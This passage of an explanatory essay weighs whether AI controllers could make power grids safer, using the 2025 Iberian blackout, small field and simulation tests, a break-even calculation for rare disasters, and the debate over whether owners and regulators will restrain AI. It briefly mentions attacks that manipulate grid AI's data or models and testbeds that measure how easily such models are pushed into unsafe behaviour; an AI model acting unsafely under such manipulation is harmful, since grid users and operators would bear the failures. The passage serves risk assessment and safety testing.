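Faster automatic control would probably have helped. The panel found in simulations that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and it recommended automatic switching for reactors. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that France's grid operator already automatically switches about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

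Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), doubts that reactors could have done so much. It argued that they are static devices, unsuited to making up for power plants that fail to adjust to changing voltage as the rules require. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because Red Eléctrica operated the reactors, while Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants, paid for EPRI's review. The panel listed both the slow reactors and the power plants' poor performance among the causes.

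Automation also caused some of the damage. Protective equipment at some plants disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Other automatic systems cut off customers as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. When voltage is too high, cutting off customers tends to raise it further. But automatic equipment also separated the peninsula from France quickly enough to keep the rest of Europe supplied, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

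The French and Swedish schemes use local controllers that react to high or low voltage, which does not require AI. An AI might have been more useful earlier in the day, when there was time to change which power plants were running. Operators switched equipment manually more than 100 times that morning, and high voltage disconnected some large customers at around 10:30. According to EPRI, operators elsewhere typically respond to such signs by starting fast hydro plants that can steady the voltage.

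An AI could have recommended that, but it could also have repeated the operators' mistake. Spain's grid had often exceeded its voltage limits without a disaster, and EPRI warns that people become less sensitive to violations that haven't caused serious harm before. A model trained on the same history might have learned that high voltage was harmless. EPRI also says that typical training simulators can't reproduce the behaviour of modern grids, which would handicap an AI trained in one as much as it would a person.

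### How do AI controllers perform in tests?

Direct comparisons are rare, and most are small. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a field test on a small local grid at Texas Tech University. Researchers ran the grid for one day with an AI controller that coordinated equipment such as solar inverters and batteries, and for one day without it. Voltage there usually runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Sandia gives no figure for the improvement, and weather or demand may have differed between the two days. The test also compared the AI with the site's ordinary equipment, so it shows little about how the AI would compare with an operator.

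The AI company ML6 tested an agent that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how they connect. The agent kept a simulated grid running through 87% of 28-day trials, compared with 65% for a simple program that always chose the best immediate step. The figures are the vendor's own, and the trials did not include an attacker like the one that crippled a similar agent in tests by Tjhay and colleagues.

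Language models have produced mixed results. In December 2025 EPRI tested leading models on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that GPT-5 did best but that the overall results were poor. Argonne National Laboratory had more success with GridMind, which uses a language model to reason about a problem and established grid software to do the calculations. GridMind consistently gave correct results on standard test grids, including with GPT-5. The surrounding software may therefore matter as much as the model. GPT-5 is now out of date, and neither test put a model in charge of a grid.

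Idaho National Laboratory can run a harder test, because its Testing for AI Grid Resilience programme can use a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. *TAIGR* lists the dangers that researchers want to study, including plausible but wrong recommendations and attacks that manipulate data or models. At the programme's first workshop, many suppliers were eager to sell AI tools but acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. The August 2025 announcement describes plans for voluntary testing and reports no results. Mjölnir, a separate U.S. Department of Energy testbed, lets energy companies upload a model and measure how easily an attacker could make it behave unsafely.

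Air traffic control offers a better model for a fair comparison. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI agents by the regulator-certified simulator course that trainee controllers must pass, with human instructors helping to assess them. Europe's grid operators could not simply copy this, because they have no common exam to give an AI. According to EPRI, some train staff only on the job, whereas North American operators are regularly tested against a common standard.

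None of these grid tests compared an AI controller with experienced operators in the same emergency, so we don't yet know whether AI would handle one better or worse than they would.

### When does a rare disaster cancel the savings?

Suppose ordinary outages cost a region $100 million a year, and an AI controller cuts that by 30%. It saves $30 million a year, but it also changes the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout in the United States. The AI breaks even when

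Δ*p* × *D* = *s* × *C*

Here Δ*p* is the increase in the yearly probability of a disaster, *D* is the cost of the disaster, *s* is the share of ordinary losses that the AI prevents, and *C* is the ordinary loss per year. With *C* and *D* in millions of dollars, Δ*p* = 0.30 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

| Change in the yearly chance of disaster | Saved on ordinary outages | Change in expected disaster cost | Net gain per year |
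|---|---|---|---|
| Down 0.1 points | $30 million | −$10 million | $40 million |
| None | $30 million | 0 | $30 million |
| Up 0.1 points | $30 million | +$10 million | $20 million |
| Up 0.3 points | $30 million | +$30 million | 0 |
| Up 1 point | $30 million | +$100 million | −$70 million |

The AI might also prevent disasters, as in the first row. If a faster controller had stopped the Iberian blackout, that one success could have been worth more than many years of small savings.

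An owner can't tell which row is right from years of good service. Suppose the grid would never have a disaster without AI, and the AI adds a 0.3% chance each year. The grid would still have a 94% chance of running for 20 years without a disaster (0.997^20). By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, the owner would need about 1,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance was below 0.3%.

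Real grids have disasters without AI too, which makes the difference even harder to see. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 2% without AI and 2.3% with it, 100 grids would have about 20 disasters over ten years without AI and 23 with it. Luck alone often shifts such a count by four or five. Pooling the grids' records also assumes that the grids fail independently, which is wrong if they share a model. And each major update creates a partly new controller with no track record.

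Owners would probably notice a 30% drop in ordinary losses within a few years, long before they could measure the added risk. They can learn more about that risk by attacking the controller in a laboratory and counting near misses than by waiting for a disaster.

Expected cost is also a poor guide when an owner cannot recover from the loss. If 333 utilities each save $30 million a year, together they save about $10 billion. If each also takes on an added 0.3% annual risk of disaster, they would expect about one extra disaster a year, which an insurance pool funded by the savings could just cover. A utility without insurance has about a 14% chance of at least one extra disaster over 50 years, and it may go bankrupt before it has saved enough to pay for one. Insurance would also fail if a flaw in a shared model caused disasters at all 333 utilities in the same year.

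Spain and Portugal restored their transmission grids by the morning after their blackout, so expected cost is a reasonable measure of most of the damage from such an event. It works less well for an attack that destroys many large transformers, and it is a bad measure for a mistaken nuclear launch. For losses like these, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability first, as regulators do for airliners, and then compare savings only among the systems that meet it.

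### Will owners and regulators hold AI back?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect owners and regulators to avoid most such gambles. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They expect a system to have to work reliably in less important roles before anyone trusts it with serious decisions. They also think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense, and that regulators should step in where market incentives are too weak.

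Self-driving cars are one of their main examples. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They expect engineers to build narrow automatic tools for the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, while people control the overall system. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

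Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer monitoring, automatic cut-offs and tight limits on what an AI can access. They say companies have often competed by cutting safety, as in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, but that regulation ended these races by making companies pay for the harm.

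Critics reply that competition and the need for speed will weaken these limits. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Engineers also see a need for speed. PNNL (2026), a US energy laboratory working with Amazon to test AI tools for grid operators, says that data centres can sharply change their demand for electricity within tens of milliseconds. Its engineer Todd Hay says that people cannot keep up and need automated tools, including AI, but he still wants a person to make the informed decision.

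Most utilities have so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. California's Genie only advises, and so does GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room. GridOptions suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines and leaves operators in full control, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

Swissgrid only partly fits their view. As they would predict, it gave its AI more authority after a successful pilot, and only for a narrow task. But Swissgrid automated to save time and money even though no rival runs the same grid, so removing competition would not remove the pressure to automate.

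Their requirement that AI prove itself first also has a weakness. A controller proves itself through a record of good service, but that record can't reveal an added risk of 0.3 points or show what an attacker will do once the controller runs something worth attacking.

Regulators have a mixed record. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the stock market's circuit breakers as a good example of regulation, but exchanges tightened them only after the flash crash of 2010. Two years later, Knight Capital's router still had no enforced limit on its losses, although the firm had a strong financial reason to want one. Relying on a first disaster to show which safeguards are needed is reasonable mainly when the losses can be recovered.

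Spain had rules that might have helped, but it enforced them weakly. Conventional power plants were supposed to match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. Some did not, and they faced no financial penalty. Grid operators knew that southern Spain was short of plants that could control voltage. In recordings that Endesa gave EPRI, they cited the market's price ranking as an obstacle to starting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators thought they could override it.

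The need for speed is the weaker part of the critics' reply, because it justifies automation but not necessarily AI. A simple controller can switch on a shunt reactor when voltage passes a limit, and an engineer can read the rule it follows. AI is more useful for slower, more complicated decisions, such as which power plants to start, but a person usually has time to check its advice on those.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can use AI even when organisations are slow to adopt it, and they list power grids among the systems with too little defence. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing of such systems, but admit that the US government has so far done little of this.
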